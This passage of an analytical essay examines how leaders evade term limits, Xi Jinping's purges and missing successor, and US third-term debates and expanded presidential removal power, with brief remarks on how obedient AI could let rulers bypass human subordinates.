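| Getting courts to reinterpret the limit | 6 | 83% | Evo Morales, Bolivia |
| Installing a successor whom the leader controls | 6 | 33% | Vladimir Putin, Russia |
| Writing a new constitution that restarts the count | 5 | 100% | Alberto Fujimori, Peru |
| Delaying the election | 3 | 100% | Joseph Kabila, Democratic Republic of Congo |

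The attempts and success rates are from Versteeg and colleagues. The rates do not show which method works best, because leaders choose a method that suits their position. For example, a president who already controls the highest court is likely to win there. Four of the five methods also account for only 20 attempts in total.

The poor record of controlled successors fits the succession dilemma. A successor gains the powers of the office and may not want to hand them back. Putin managed to control his successor in 2008, when Dmitry Medvedev became president and Putin went on directing the government as prime minister. But in Angola, President José Eduardo dos Santos chose João Lourenço to follow him in 2017, and within two months Lourenço had removed dos Santos's daughter from the head of the state oil company.

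Versteeg and colleagues also found that the public stopped most of the attempts that failed. Amending a constitution takes time and happens in the open, so it gives political parties, students, trade unions and clergy something to unite against. In Burkina Faso and Paraguay, protesters set fire to the parliament. The only court to halt an attempt was Colombia's Constitutional Court, which barred Álvaro Uribe from seeking a third term in 2010. Niger's court tried to stop its president and failed. In 30 per cent of the successful cases, courts helped the president stay.

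This is evidence against relying mainly on judges to restrain a leader, but the study probably understates the effect of courts. It counts an attempt only when a leader took real steps to stay in office. Jerry Rawlings of Ghana later admitted that he had wanted another term but had not tried for one because he knew he would fail. If some presidents held back because they expected a court to rule against them, the courts restrained them, but the data don't show it. Leaving out leaders who held back also makes evasion look more successful than it would be if every tempted leader tried.

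Of the 60 attempts, 46 came from leaders who had first won power in democratic elections, so an election does not guarantee that the winner will leave. Few of the attempts came from consolidated democracies. But calling a democracy consolidated is a judgement about how the country has behaved so far, and that judgement can change, which is why third-term talk in the United States is relevant.

The design of the limit may matter too. Dixon and Landau (2020) argue in *Constitutional End Games* that would-be authoritarians are more likely to obey a temporary bar on holding office than a permanent one, because they can hope to return. Rivals can use the interval to build support. By that reasoning, the permanent American bar may not be the best model. But a temporary bar also risks letting the leader back in. Russia's constitution once barred only a third consecutive term, so Putin obeyed it,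 and he was president again four years later.

### From these countries to two great powers

Very little of this evidence comes from countries like the United States and China. The 57 leaders whose deaths Jones and Olken studied include two from China, Mao and Deng, but none from the Soviet Union, and no American president, since Franklin Roosevelt died before their growth data begin. Most of the others ran much smaller countries, such as Guinea, Panama or Iceland. Only nine states have nuclear weapons now, too few for researchers to learn much from statistics about how personalist rule affects them.

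A country's size could make its leader matter more or less. A great power has a vast bureaucracy, whose officials may slow a leader down or quietly ignore him. But a capable state also gives him more means to carry out his decisions. Jones and Olken found no leader effects on average in the poorest countries, and they speculate that rulers there lacked the state capacity to change much, for good or ill. Chinese and American leaders have that capacity, so their choices might matter more than those of the typical ruler in the sample.

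The studies of personalism also don't establish that personal power causes war, repression or the pursuit of nuclear weapons. A ruler who has just survived a coup plot will purge officers and build up his own guard, and he will probably jail more people. A foreign threat could lead him to concentrate power and start a nuclear programme. In either case, personalism would be partly a symptom of the crisis. Following one country over time removes permanent differences between countries, but it doesn't remove the effect of a crisis that increases both personalism and the outcome being studied. Random deaths of leaders solve a similar problem for measuring the effect of leaders, but nobody has found a random event that makes a ruler more personalist without changing anything else.

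A foreign government that sees a rival's leader purging his generals has reason to expect and prepare for more danger, whether personal power causes aggression or both result from the same troubles. The distinction matters more to people who hope to reduce the danger by strengthening constraints, because their plan works only if weak constraints are a cause.

Every ruler in these studies, even the most personalist, depended on human subordinates. Popular resistance, which stopped more attempts to evade term limits than any other check, relies most on that dependence. When protesters burned the parliament in Burkina Faso in October 2014, President Blaise Compaoré had been in power for 27 years and still commanded an army. He resigned the next day, and his officers took over the government instead of crushing the revolt for him. AI that could do a soldier's job would let a ruler crush a revolt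 without his officers' cooperation.

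## Xi Jinping's hold on power and the missing successor

Mao Zedong ruled China until he died in 1976, and the officials who survived his last years did not want another leader for life. In August 1980 Deng Xiaoping told the Politburo that good institutions could stop bad people from doing as they pleased, that bad institutions could push even good people into doing harm, and that this had happened to Mao. He listed lifelong tenure and too much power in one person's hands among the system's faults.

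The 1982 constitution turned part of the speech into law by limiting the president, the vice-president, the premier and several other state officials to two consecutive five-year terms. The party's own constitution, rewritten the same year, stated that no official was entitled to hold a post for life, but it set no term limit for the general secretary. There was also no term limit for the chairman of the CMC, a post that Deng kept until 1989, when he was 85.

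The party relied on custom where the law set no rules. According to KIOS's *All the president's men* (2022), Deng persuaded other party leaders to accept an unwritten system in which leaders retired at flexible ages, served about ten years at the top, and were succeeded by people the party had promoted and groomed several years ahead. From 2002, the retirement custom was that a leader aged 67 at the time of a party congress could stay on, and one aged 68 should retire.

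Even before Xi, leaders bent these customs when it suited them. In 1997 Jiang Zemin used an age limit of 70 to retire a rival, Qiao Shi, although he was 71 himself. Jiang led the party for 13 years and kept command of the army for two more after handing the party to Hu Jintao in 2002. China Leadership Monitor describes being chosen as heir before Hu as a "kiss of death", because every earlier heir ended up dead, purged, ousted or marginalised. Hu is the only leader who both took over and left on schedule. Scholars who cited China as an autocracy that had solved succession were relying on very few cases.

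### The 2018 amendment

Article 79 of China's constitution limited the president and vice-president to two consecutive terms. On 11 March 2018 the National People's Congress, China's legislature, removed that limit by 2,958 votes to 2, with 3 abstentions and one invalid ballot. The change was part of a package of 21 amendments, which also added the party's leadership to the constitution's first article and set up the National Supervisory Commission, giving anti-corruption investigators authority over all public officials, including those outside the party. The premier and other senior state officials kept their two-term limits.

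Xinhua, the state news agency, had published the proposal on 25 February, which left two weeks for objections. Li Datong, a former editor at the state-run *China Youth Daily*, circulated an open letter urging Beijing's deputies to vote against it. He argued that the limit was the most effective legal barrier to one-man rule, and that removing it would sow the seeds of chaos. Few others objected under their own names, and censors deleted criticism of the change from social media.

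Officials defended the amendment as a matter of consistency. The posts of general secretary and CMC chairman had no term limit, and officials said one person should hold both of them and the presidency, an arrangement they called "three-in-one" leadership. Xi gave foreign visitors the same explanation, and the Financial Times reported that he told them he opposed lifelong rule. He did not say how long he intended to stay.

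The official case has some merit. One person has held all three posts for most of the time since 1993, and foreign governments want to deal with a head of state who can keep his promises. But the party could also have made the posts consistent by limiting the other two to two terms, which would have been closer to what Deng asked for in 1980.

The amendment changed little in law. Without it, Xi would have had to give up the presidency in March 2023, but he could have kept running the party and the army while someone else was president, as Deng did.

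The amendment mattered more as a signal to officials, five years ahead, that Xi did not plan to leave on schedule. Opponents of his policies could no longer expect to wait him out, and would-be successors had no date to prepare for. Xi had also learned that he could remove the best-known safeguard of the post-Mao period with only two votes against.

The vote is weak evidence of what the public thought. Stephen Nicholson and Haifeng Huang ran survey experiments in China that year, and 59.6 per cent of people asked directly supported removing the limit. They also ran a list experiment, in which people say only how many statements on a list they agree with, and half of them see a list with the sensitive statement added. The difference between the two halves' average counts gives an estimate of support for that statement, which was 37 per cent. The margin of error was wide enough that a majority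 may have backed the change, but the gap between the direct and indirect results suggests that many people gave the answer they thought was expected.

### Third terms and purges

By custom, the 2017 congress should have promoted Xi's likely successor to the Standing Committee, as the 2007 congress had promoted Xi. It promoted nobody of the right age. In October 2022, at 69, Xi passed the customary retirement age and began a third term as general secretary, and the legislature unanimously gave him a third term as president the following March. By then he had removed both men analysts once expected to succeed him. Sun Zhengcai, the party chief of Chongqing, was ousted in a corruption investigation in 2017, and Hu Chunhua lost his Politburo seat in 2022.

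Xi also changed how the party picks its leaders. He reportedly became Hu's heir partly because he beat Li Keqiang, later his premier, in a straw poll of senior officials. According to Asia Society's *Xi Jinping’s Succession Dilemma* (2024), Xi replaced such polls with private interviews after 2012. Only the people who run the interviews know what everyone said, so other officials can no longer see how much support each candidate has, as they could with a poll.

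Xi's anti-corruption campaign began as soon as he took office. At the end of October 2026, a party discipline official told reporters that it had punished 7.9 million people, including more than 960 senior officials, according to KJZZ's *Key takeaways from this week's political meeting in Beijing* (2026). Hardly any of those people could have challenged Xi, so the campaign can't be mainly about his rivals. But at the top it has removed many people he had promoted himself, especially in the army.

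Dessein and Roctus (2025) describe how the Central Military Commission (CMC) shrank from seven members to four. Digi24's *Generalii dispar, dosarele rămân*, which summarises a *Foreign Affairs* essay, covers the investigations that reduced it to two.

| Member in October 2022 | Role | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Xi Jinping | Chairman | Remains in office |
| Zhang Youxia | Vice-chairman | Investigation announced in January 2026; the party later expelled him |
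| He Weidong | Vice-chairman | The party expelled him in October 2025 |
| Li Shangfu | Member, later defence minister | The party expelled him in 2024 |
| Liu Zhenli | Member, chief of the joint staff | Investigation announced in January 2026 |
| Miao Hua | Member, head of political work | Suspended in 2024; the party expelled him in October 2025 |
| Zhang Shengmin | Member, head of discipline | Became vice-chairman in October 2025 |

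He Weidong was the first serving vice-chairman of the Central Military Commission known to have lost both his party membership and his place in the army, according to CNA's *China names new Central Military Commission vice chair*. The purge has also reached the commission's General Office, in effect Xi's military secretariat. Two successive heads of that office have fallen, according to *In the name of discipline, Xi has centralised power further*, an opinion article in The Indian Express.

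The official charge is usually corruption, and some of the corruption is probably real. The Chinese military spends enormous sums in secret, and officers have long been accused of selling promotions. But the charges against Zhang Youxia, who had been the highest-ranking officer after Xi, also included disloyalty and forming factions, according to Mint's *Who is Zhang Shengmin?*. Outsiders can't check the evidence for these charges because the investigations and trials are secret.

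Whichever charge was true, Xi chose badly or changed his mind about five of the six officers who joined him on the commission in 2022. By then he had led the army for ten years and could investigate anyone. If he missed corruption that serious, he was poorly informed about the people closest to him. If the officers were loyal and competent, he removed them without good reason. Neither possibility is reassuring, because Xi picks everyone who might have to tell him he is wrong.

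### The Fifth Plenum

A plenum is a full meeting of the Central Committee, usually held about once a year. The current committee held its Fifth Plenum in Beijing from 26 to 29 October 2026. According to Xinhua's *CPC plenum concludes, adopting resolution on persevering with full, rigorous Party self-governance* (2026), the communiqué announced a resolution on party discipline and set the party's next congress, its 21st, for the second half of 2027. Fifth plenums usually deal with the five-year economic plan, but the leadership had dealt with it a year earlier.

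Attendance shows how far the purges have gone. Of the 376 full and alternate members that the 2022 congress elected, 279 (74 per cent) came, down from 315 (84 per cent) a year earlier. (Alternates attend without a vote and fill vacant seats.) Hürriyet Daily News' *China adopts measures to tighten discipline in Communist Party* (2026) describes the 2026 turnout as the lowest since Mao's death. ABC Color's *China eleva al Politburó al único militar que permanece junto a Xi* (2026) points out that not all of the 97 absent members are in trouble, since some may have died or fallen ill.

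The plenum confirmed the expulsion of 33 people from the party, up from 14 a year earlier. They included Zhang Youxia, the former Xinjiang party chief Ma Xingrui, and Liu Jianchao, a diplomat many had expected to become foreign minister. Chen Gang, a researcher at the National University of Singapore, estimated in The Straits Times' *China’s Communist Party pledges tighter discipline ahead of 2027 congress* that the party has now expelled about a fifth of the committee's full members. That is roughly 5 per cent a year, among people who had all survived a decade of Xi's campaign when they were elected.

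The party's charter requires two-thirds of the Central Committee to approve the expulsion of one of its members, which on paper is a check on the leader. Chen takes the result of the vote as a sign that the whole party has endorsed Xi's campaign. But a vote in favour is very weak evidence of support, because a member who voted against an expulsion would have been defending someone whom investigators had already called corrupt or disloyal, and might have become the next target.

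General Zhang Shengmin, the only member left on the CMC besides Xi, joined the Politburo. He was the first person to do so between congresses since 1994, according to Neil Thomas, who studies Chinese politics at the Asia Society Policy Institute. Xi did not fill the commission's empty seats. The Indian Express article suggests that he did not want to vet candidates now and then repeat the process before the 2027 congress. If so, he would rather leave China's highest military body almost empty for a year than risk another bad appointment.

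Most observers expect Xi to take a fourth term as general secretary at that congress. *China elevates a military general to the Politburo* (2026), an agency report on the plenum published by NPR, and The Straits Times both call this "widely expected". The communiqué does not announce it. Xulio Ríos, a Spanish specialist on China, told the news agency EFE that the lack of an heir makes another term more likely but doesn't guarantee it.

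The formal process for the 2027 party congress has begun. The party will choose 2,360 delegates by the end of June 2027 and will reject any candidate it finds politically unsuitable, whatever their other merits, according to Head Topics' *시진핑, 2027년 당대회서 4연임 유력…중국 권력 구조 변화*. The legislature will choose the president separately in 2028. If Xi served another full term as both party leader and president, he would lead the party until 2032, when he would be 79, and remain president until 2033.

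### If Xi died tomorrow

If Xi has a 3 per cent chance each year of dying or becoming too ill to govern, the chance of that happening in the six years before the 2032 congress is about 17 per cent (1 − 0.97⁶). The 3 per cent figure is an assumption, but no plausible figure for a man of 73 would make the risk negligible.

The state constitution covers only the presidency, which passes automatically to the vice-president. Under the party's rules, a plenum elects the general secretary, who must be a member of the Politburo Standing Committee. The Politburo calls the plenum, but the general secretary calls the Politburo, so when that post is vacant nobody clearly has the authority to start the process. Asia Society suggests that the official who runs the party's Secretariat, currently Cai Qi, could claim the right to call the Politburo.

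He might not need many votes. Asia Society reads the rules as requiring 103 of the 205 full members to attend a plenum, and a majority of those attending to approve a decision. In theory, then, 52 people could choose China's leader, if they included the 13 Politburo members needed to call the meeting. In practice, they would also need the support of the police, the army and the state media.

Vacancies on the CMC, which commands the armed forces, make this worse. If Xi died before filling them, its only remaining member would be Zhang Shengmin, a career political officer and investigator. Zhang would not automatically become chairman, but anyone who hoped to lead the party would want his support. The historian Joseph Torigian, whose book on the struggle after Mao is one of Asia Society's main sources, found that personal prestige and control of armed force mattered more in that struggle than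 policy or formal rules.

Asia Society expects any successor to be weaker than Xi, because he would not have had decades to fill the party with his own people. That could lead to more shared decisions and more open debate about the economy. But a new leader might use force abroad to prove that he commanded the army, as Deng arguably did when he invaded Vietnam in 1979. Asia Society expects less change in the competition with the United States, since both governments now treat it as a priority whoever is in office.

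### The candidates

Besides the rivalry that any heir creates, Xi has his own reasons for not naming one. Allies he passed over might resent the choice, and he has jailed so many people that retirement could be dangerous for him and his family. He has also said that the Soviet Union made a fatal mistake when it chose Mikhail Gorbachev as leader, according to Deccan Herald's *China Leadership*, a New York Times reprint. Gorbachev rose through the party as a reliable official, so Xi has reason to doubt that an heir who seems loyal now would stay loyal.

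Few people would want to be Xi's successor anyway. Mao's first heir, Liu Shaoqi, died in prison, and his second, Lin Biao, died in a plane crash while fleeing the country. Gazeta Prawna's *Xi Jinping dożywotnim przywódcą Chin?* quotes the political scientist Victor Shih, who said in 2022 that nobody in the party was eager to be named.

The candidate Ríos would watch is Ding Xuexiang, 64, who was Xi's personal secretary for years. Ding is already on the Standing Committee, but he has never run a province, which the party used to expect of its leader. Ríos sees no conclusive sign that Xi has chosen him. By the 2032 congress, Ding would be about 70, older than the retirement custom once allowed.

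Some observers had preferred Chen Jining, the party secretary of Shanghai, as Xi's successor. On 24 November 2026 Xinhua announced that Chen was under investigation, according to *Xi Jinping's Succession Conundrum* (Yang, 2026). Yang, a Chinese dissident who lives in the United States, attributes this to the succession dilemma. That may be right, but the party confirmed 33 expulsions that year, and Chen could have come under investigation for reasons unrelated to the succession.

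The Chinese writer Deng Yuwen looks further down the hierarchy, at the reshuffle of provincial leaders in the weeks before the plenum. Fakti's *Xi Jinping knows what kind of successor he is looking for* summarises his essay for the magazine Foreign Policy. Officials born between 1964 and 1969 were becoming provincial party secretaries, and officials born in the 1970s were becoming governors. The best known of the younger group is Zhu Zhongming, born in 1972, who became acting mayor of Shanghai in September. Deng Yuwen thinks a pool of candidates is forming, that Xi wants ability as well as loyalty, and that no heir is likely to emerge before the 2027 congress.

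The ages fit his account. Xi was 54 when the party put him in line for the leadership, five years before he took over. Zhu will be 55 in 2027 and 60 in 2032, so either congress could promote him. But a large age group would be moving up the ranks even if Xi had no plan, because provincial posts have to be filled. Predictions about named individuals also have a poor record. In 2017 a Foreign Policy article said that Xi had already picked Chen Min'er, who has still not reached the Standing Committee.

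Asia Society's analysis of the factions is also out of date. In 2024 it judged that officials with ties to Fujian, where Xi once worked, were the best placed to use force in a succession struggle. In 2025 the party expelled two of the men the analysis named, He Weidong and Miao Hua.

### What the purges mean for his position

Neil Thomas and two colleagues at the Asia Society Policy Institute argue, in comments that EFE reports, that the more power Xi concentrates, the harder it is to prepare anyone to inherit it. An heir would also be a subordinate whose decisions he couldn't fully control or predict, so he protects himself for now by delaying the choice. They see the missing heir as a sign of strength in the short run but a danger to the party in the long run.

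Jonathan Czin and Allie Matthias of Brookings also expect Xi to stay and think the plenum prepared the way for a fourth term, but they put more weight on the damage. Xi has turned the campaign on his own allies, and while he can find new officials, he can't easily replace the trust he has lost. They warn that he may become more isolated.

The Foreign Affairs essay that Digi24 summarises is more optimistic about the party. It argues that the party has purged its members in much the same way for a century, mostly to frighten and reform officials so that they stay and obey. If that is right, Western analysts who read each purge as a sign of collapse have misunderstood what holds the party together. The party did survive far worse purges under Mao, which supports the essay's argument. But survival is a low standard, since the party also survived the Great Leap Forward famine, which killed millions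 of Chinese people.

A few people have predicted that Xi will soon be out of power. In the summer of 2025, rumours spread that retired party elders wanted to remove him. The Tony Blair Institute doubted them, because he still dominated the state media and the changes in the army seemed not to be directed against him. In *Terminal Authority*, Ajirotutu, Cheung and colleagues (2025) likewise found no visible sign that he had lost authority. After the plenum that October, the author Steven Mosher told California Insider that Xi's "days are numbered".

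Some of these claims were specific enough to test. Asia Sentinel's *Xi Retains Leadership After Power Struggle* quoted an analyst who thought it unclear whether Xi or Zhang Youxia had the upper hand in the army. Three months later the defence ministry announced that Zhang was under investigation, and Xi still commands the army. By August 2026 there were new rumours, which Chiang Rai Times' *Is China's Xi Jinping Preparing to Step Down?* reported alongside the Lowy Institute's view that Xi might retire in 2027 or 2032. Lowy did not claim to know of a plan for him to do so.

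The evidence strongly suggests that Xi will stay in power. We should not be too confident, though, because a competent plot against him would show no visible signs. Nikita Khrushchev's colleagues removed him in 1964 while he was on holiday, and few outsiders expected it.

### Whether Xi rules alone

Geddes, Wright and Frantz's eight questions about personal power are a rough way to judge how far China has moved from party rule to one-man rule. Xi seems to decide who gets high office and who sits on the Standing Committee, and by Shih's account its members no longer dare to disagree with him. He controls the security forces, promotes officers for political loyalty and purges them without a fair trial. About six of the eight answers therefore point to personalist rule. The other two don't, because he did not create the Communist Party, and the unit that guards China's leaders existed long before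 him. Other people might score some of these differently, since they depend on what happens in private.

Xi's own words suggest that he is not all-powerful. In a January 2026 speech, published in the party journal *Qiushi* on 15 October, he complained that officials failed to carry out some directives or carried them out wrongly. He also criticised officials who proclaim their loyalty and then do as they like. Thomas and his colleagues caution against confusing his dominance with omnipotence, because about 100 million party members are difficult to control. Xi could have exaggerated the problem to justify another round of discipline, but he would be unlikely to publicise it if he wanted to look invincible.

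There are also fainter signs of restraint. Some observers expected the plenum's communiqué to call Xi the "People's Leader", which would have raised his status further, but it did not. Either his colleagues resisted the title or he didn't want it, and outsiders can't tell which. The communiqué also calls for more democracy inside the party and tighter rules on how "number ones", the top officials in each organisation, use their power, according to HK01's *五中全會：增選中央軍委副主席張升民為中央政治局委員* (2026). But the same passage insists on the centralised leadership of the party's top body, which Xi heads, and the rules on number ones are evidently meant for provincial secretaries and ministers.

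None of this really constrains Xi. When a county official ignores an order from Beijing, the order still stands, and Xi can punish the official. Xi would be constrained if the Central Committee refused to confirm an expulsion or the Standing Committee voted him down, but there is no public evidence that either has happened in recent years. The Central Committee still has the legal power to replace him. To use it, dozens of members would have to trust one another with their lives while the party is expelling about one in twenty committee members a year.

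Fear may also be making local officials very cautious, KJZZ notes, because they don't want to attract inspectors. Specialists disagree about what this means for the risk of war. Thomas thinks Xi is unlikely to risk using force over Taiwan until he is more comfortable with the party he leads. The Indian Express article warns instead that frightened commanders may act aggressively to prove their loyalty. Both could be right, since Xi might avoid a planned invasion while an officer on a disputed border starts a clash without orders from Beijing.

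Xi can decide almost anything, but for now he depends on millions of people to carry out his decisions, and some of them don't. Obedient AI would end this foot-dragging, which protects Chinese people from some of his mistakes but also spoils some of his better policies.

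## Third-term talk and presidential power in the United States

American presidents also complain about officials who ignore them, and since 2025 Trump has gained much more power to dismiss those officials. Unlike Xi, he has a fixed date for leaving office, 20 January 2029, though he often talks about running again. Whether he could stay past that date is a separate question from whether existing checks can still constrain the presidency, because his successor will inherit the powers he has gained even if he leaves on time.

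### The word "elected"

Franklin Roosevelt became the first president to win a third term in 1940, and he won a fourth in 1944. The states ratified the 22nd Amendment in 1951 to stop later presidents from winning a third term. IBTimes UK's *Trump Admits He Would 'Love' to Run Again in 2028* quotes the amendment's main clause: "No person shall be elected to the office of the President more than twice." Trump won in 2016 and 2024, so he has reached the limit, even though his terms were not consecutive. Russia's old rule, by contrast, let Putin return after a gap.

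Arguments about loopholes in the Twenty-Second Amendment depend on the word "elected". In 1947 the House passed a version that would have made a two-term president ineligible to hold the office at all. The Senate changed it, and the final text only forbids electing such a president again. In a 1999 article in the *Minnesota Law Review*, Bruce Peabody and Scott Gant argued that a two-term president could therefore still return to office in other ways, such as by winning the vice-presidency and succeeding a president who died or resigned.

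The 12th Amendment, ratified in 1804, seems to block that route because it bars anyone "constitutionally ineligible to the office of President" from being vice-president. Peabody and Gant argued that eligibility refers to the original Constitution's requirements of age, citizenship and residence, which a two-term president still meets. On their reading, he may not be elected president again, but he may still serve as president.

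There are good arguments against Peabody and Gant's reading. Samuel Johnson's dictionary, a standard reference in 1804, defined "eligible" as "fit to be chosen", which suggests that a two-term president is ineligible because voters are not allowed to choose one again. The people who wrote the 22nd Amendment also wanted to prevent another presidency as long as Roosevelt's, which this reading would allow. IBTimes UK reports that experts interviewed by FactCheck.org called the loophole implausible. No court has ruled on it, because no two-term president has tried to use it. An attempt would probably fail, but Versteeg and colleagues found that courts in other countries have often reinterpreted clearer limits than this one for a president they favoured.

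The plan also has a practical flaw. Vance, for example, would have to win the presidency with Trump as his running mate, take the oath and then resign, but nobody could force him to resign once he was president. Dos Santos made a similar mistake in Angola when he expected his chosen successor to protect his family's interests.

Alan Dershowitz, a retired Harvard law professor who defended Trump at his first impeachment trial, has written a book titled *Could President Trump Constitutionally Serve a Third Term?* He told *The Wall Street Journal* in December 2025 that the Constitution was unclear on the question. In one of his scenarios, the electors who formally choose the president abstain and Congress picks Trump, so he is selected rather than elected. But the 12th Amendment lets the House choose only among the three candidates with the most electoral votes, so at least one elector would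 have to vote for him. Americans have also always described the House's choice of John Quincy Adams in 1825 as an election.

Changing the Constitution would avoid these arguments. Three days after Trump's second inauguration, Andy Ogles, a Republican congressman from Tennessee, proposed an amendment that would allow a third term only for presidents whose first two terms were not consecutive. It would let Trump run again, but not Barack Obama, George W. Bush or Bill Clinton.

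An amendment normally needs two-thirds of each chamber of Congress (290 representatives and 67 senators) and then three-quarters of the states (38). After the November 2026 elections, Republicans will hold at most 207 House seats and 46 Senate seats. Even if every Republican voted for Ogles's amendment, it would need at least 83 Democrats in the House and 21 in the Senate, and any 13 states could still block it. Two-thirds of the state legislatures could instead call a convention to propose amendments, but its proposals would also need ratification by 38 states.

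### What Trump has said

On 30 March 2025 Trump told NBC News that he was "not joking" about a third term and that there were "methods" for getting one. According to IBTimes UK, when the interviewer described the plan in which Vance would win and then step aside, Trump agreed that it was one possibility. In May he told the same interviewer that he would be "an eight-year president". In October he said he would love to run, but ruled out the vice-presidential route as "too cute". A day later, after Republican House Speaker Mike Johnson had said he saw no way to change the Constitution, Trump acknowledged that he was "not allowed to run".

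The talk resumed in 2026. OK!'s *Donald Trump Says He Has 'the Right to Run Again'* (2026) reports that Trump wore a "Trump 2028" hat at the White House Correspondents' Association dinner on 24 July and announced that he intended to run for president a fourth time, calling the news "somewhat of a scoop". The following month he called the law against it "very strong", according to Roll Call's *Trump keeps 2028 door cracked* (2026). AP's *Trump 2028?* (2026) reports that he told supporters in Pennsylvania, Georgia and Michigan that he might be sitting at home watching television while his successor claims credit for his work.

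At a rally in Sioux City, Iowa, on 20 October, Trump said that Democrats had stolen the 2020 election from him, a claim courts rejected dozens of times, so "I have the right to run again". But he also told the crowd that he had studied the amendment "forever" and that there was "not a lot of wiggle room", according to The Daily Beast's *Trump Floats Desperate Bid to Cling On to Power*. Ten days later he recorded a podcast interview, which the *New York Post* released the day before the midterm elections. He said he would "love to run again" but that the amendment's language was "very exacting". MundoNow's *Trump Says He Would Love to Run Again in 2028* (2026) quotes him adding that it was "not a big deal", because he had more than two years left.

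Trump has conceded the point too often for these remarks to be good evidence of a plan. He also has not taken any step that Versteeg and colleagues would count as an attempt to evade a term limit, such as backing an amendment, asking a court for a ruling or getting his name onto a state's primary ballot.

Talk of a third term may be useful to Trump even if he means to leave, because a departing president has less to offer allies and less to threaten opponents with. Roll Call cites a professor who said that Roosevelt's hedging about a third term kept other Democrats "frozen" during the 1940 campaign. Roosevelt then ran and won, but no amendment barred a third term at the time.

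Trump's conduct after losing the 2020 election is a better reason for concern than the "Trump 2028" hats. He pressed Georgia's chief election official to "find" enough votes to reverse the state's result, and he pressed Vice President Mike Pence to reject electoral votes in Congress. Both refused. His supporters stormed the Capitol on 6 January 2021, and on returning to office he pardoned about 1,500 of them.

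A 2022 law somewhat strengthened the rules for counting electoral votes. It states that the vice-president's role is purely ceremonial, and requires a fifth of each chamber to support an objection before Congress considers it. Vance, who would preside over the count in January 2029, has said that in Pence's place he would have asked states for alternative sets of electors.

Even a deadlocked or postponed election would not keep Trump in office, because the 20th Amendment ends his term at noon on 20 January. To stay in power after that, he would need soldiers, police and officials to keep obeying him, even though most of them would know he was no longer president.

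### Successors, and what happens if Trump dies

Trump has two obvious heirs, Vance and Marco Rubio, the secretary of state. In October 2025 he praised both and doubted that anyone would run against them. Rubio told *Vanity Fair* that December that he would support Vance if Vance ran, but Vance has not committed to running. In RadarOnline's *Donald Trump, 80, Teases He Wants to Campaign for a Third Term* (2026), Vance says "of course there's a chance" that he will not run, partly because he has four young children and his wife dislikes politics. At the Sioux City rally, Trump said he didn't know who the next president would be.

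Trump, like Xi, avoids naming an heir, but the consequences are milder in the United States. An American heir can run for president in 2028 and, if elected, take office in January 2029 without a coup. Trump's endorsement would help in a Republican primary but would not decide the general election.

If Trump died, Vance would become president and nominate a new vice-president, whom both chambers of Congress would have to confirm. Until they did, the speaker of the House would be next in line. From January 2027 the speaker will probably be Hakeem Jeffries, a Democrat. The Senate's president pro tempore, usually the longest-serving senator of the majority party, comes after the speaker, and then Rubio.

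An average American man of 80 has about a 6 per cent chance of dying within a year. At that rate, Trump's chance of dying before his term ends is about 13 per cent (1 − 0.94^2.2), though a president gets better medical care than most men of his age.

The date of a handover would also affect how long Vance could serve. Under the 22nd Amendment, someone who serves more than two years of another president's term can be elected president only once. Vance could serve a little over six years at most if he took over before 20 January 2027, and almost ten if he took over after that date.

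The rules deal less well with a president who stays in office while his judgement fails. Under the 25th Amendment, the vice-president and a majority of the cabinet can declare him unable to do the job, and the vice-president then takes over immediately. If the president objects, they have four days to repeat the declaration, and Congress then has 21 days to decide. He gets his powers back unless two-thirds of each chamber agree that he is unable to do the job. Removing a president for misconduct is easier, because impeachment requires only a simple majority in the House before the Senate convicts by two-thirds. The cabinet members who would have to declare him unable also owe their jobs to him, and he could dismiss them if he learned of the plan.

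Nobody has ever used this procedure against a president, but everyone knows in advance who decides and how, which isn't true under the party's rules in China.

### Who can fire whom

Trump's second term has greatly changed the president's power over his own officials. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided 6–3 on 29 June 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court considered his dismissal of Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The FTC enforces about 80 laws on business, and its powers extend to AI companies. Congress had allowed presidents to remove the FTC's five commissioners only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or misconduct. Trump accused Slaughter of none of these, but told her that her service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities.

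The Court sided with him and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, which had protected such commissioners since 1935. The ruling's logic extends to other bodies whose members Trump has fired, including the National Labor Relations Board and the Merit Systems Protection Board, according to The Tribune's *US Supreme Court expands presidential power*. The president can now dismiss members of the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears appeals from civil servants who say the government dismissed them unlawfully.

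Chief Justice John Roberts based the ruling on the unitary executive theory. The Constitution gives "the executive Power" to one president, who can't carry out the laws alone and so acts through subordinates. Under the theory, he can't answer for what they do if he can't remove them. Roberts quoted Alexander Hamilton's warning that sharing executive power among several people "tends to conceal faults and destroy responsibility". Some delegates in 1787 feared that a single president would become a monarch, and others replied that he would be the best safeguard against monarchy, because everyone would know whom to blame.

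Supporters add that officials who were independent of the president often answered to nobody. Caruso (2026), in *Supreme Court rules for presidential removal power in Trump v. Slaughter*, argues that members of agencies like the FTC could make policy, prosecute people for breaking it and judge the cases, with "no meaningful check on their power". Smith (2026), in *Trump v. Slaughter*, stresses that the ruling applies to any president, so a Democrat who wins in 2028 will be able to dismiss Trump's appointees as easily as Trump dismissed Slaughter.

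Americans who dislike unelected regulators have good reason to find this argument attractive. But it relies on voters to punish a president who misuses his officials, and a second-term president never faces the voters again, so they can punish only his party. Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote in dissent that the decision leaves the president with "far greater power than ever before" (quoted in Los Angeles Times, *Supreme Court*, 2026).

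On the same day, the Court protected one institution, the Federal Reserve, which is the central bank. In *Trump v. Cook* it ruled five to four that Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor, could stay in her post while she fought Trump's attempt to fire her over alleged mortgage fraud, which she denies. Roberts wrote that letting Trump remove her in the meantime would turn her legal protection into "little more than at-will employment", according to Ballotpedia. The ruling requires a hearing and evidence, but it leaves open whether Trump can eventually remove her.

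It is also unclear how far down the ranks *Slaughter* applies. Gillian Metzger, a law professor at Columbia University, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the ruling's language was "exceptionally broad" and might give Trump direct control over virtually all federal employees, because the Court made no exception for the laws that protect civil servants from arbitrary dismissal.

The administration was already weakening those laws. In February 2026 it completed a rule that lets the president move an estimated 50,000 career officials in policy jobs, about 2 per cent of the federal workforce, into a category with far less job protection. Administration officials say managers must be able to remove poor performers and people who obstruct an elected president's policies. The rule forbids political loyalty tests, but critics doubt that anyone could enforce that ban, since officials moved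 into the new category lose their right to appeal to the Merit Systems Protection Board.

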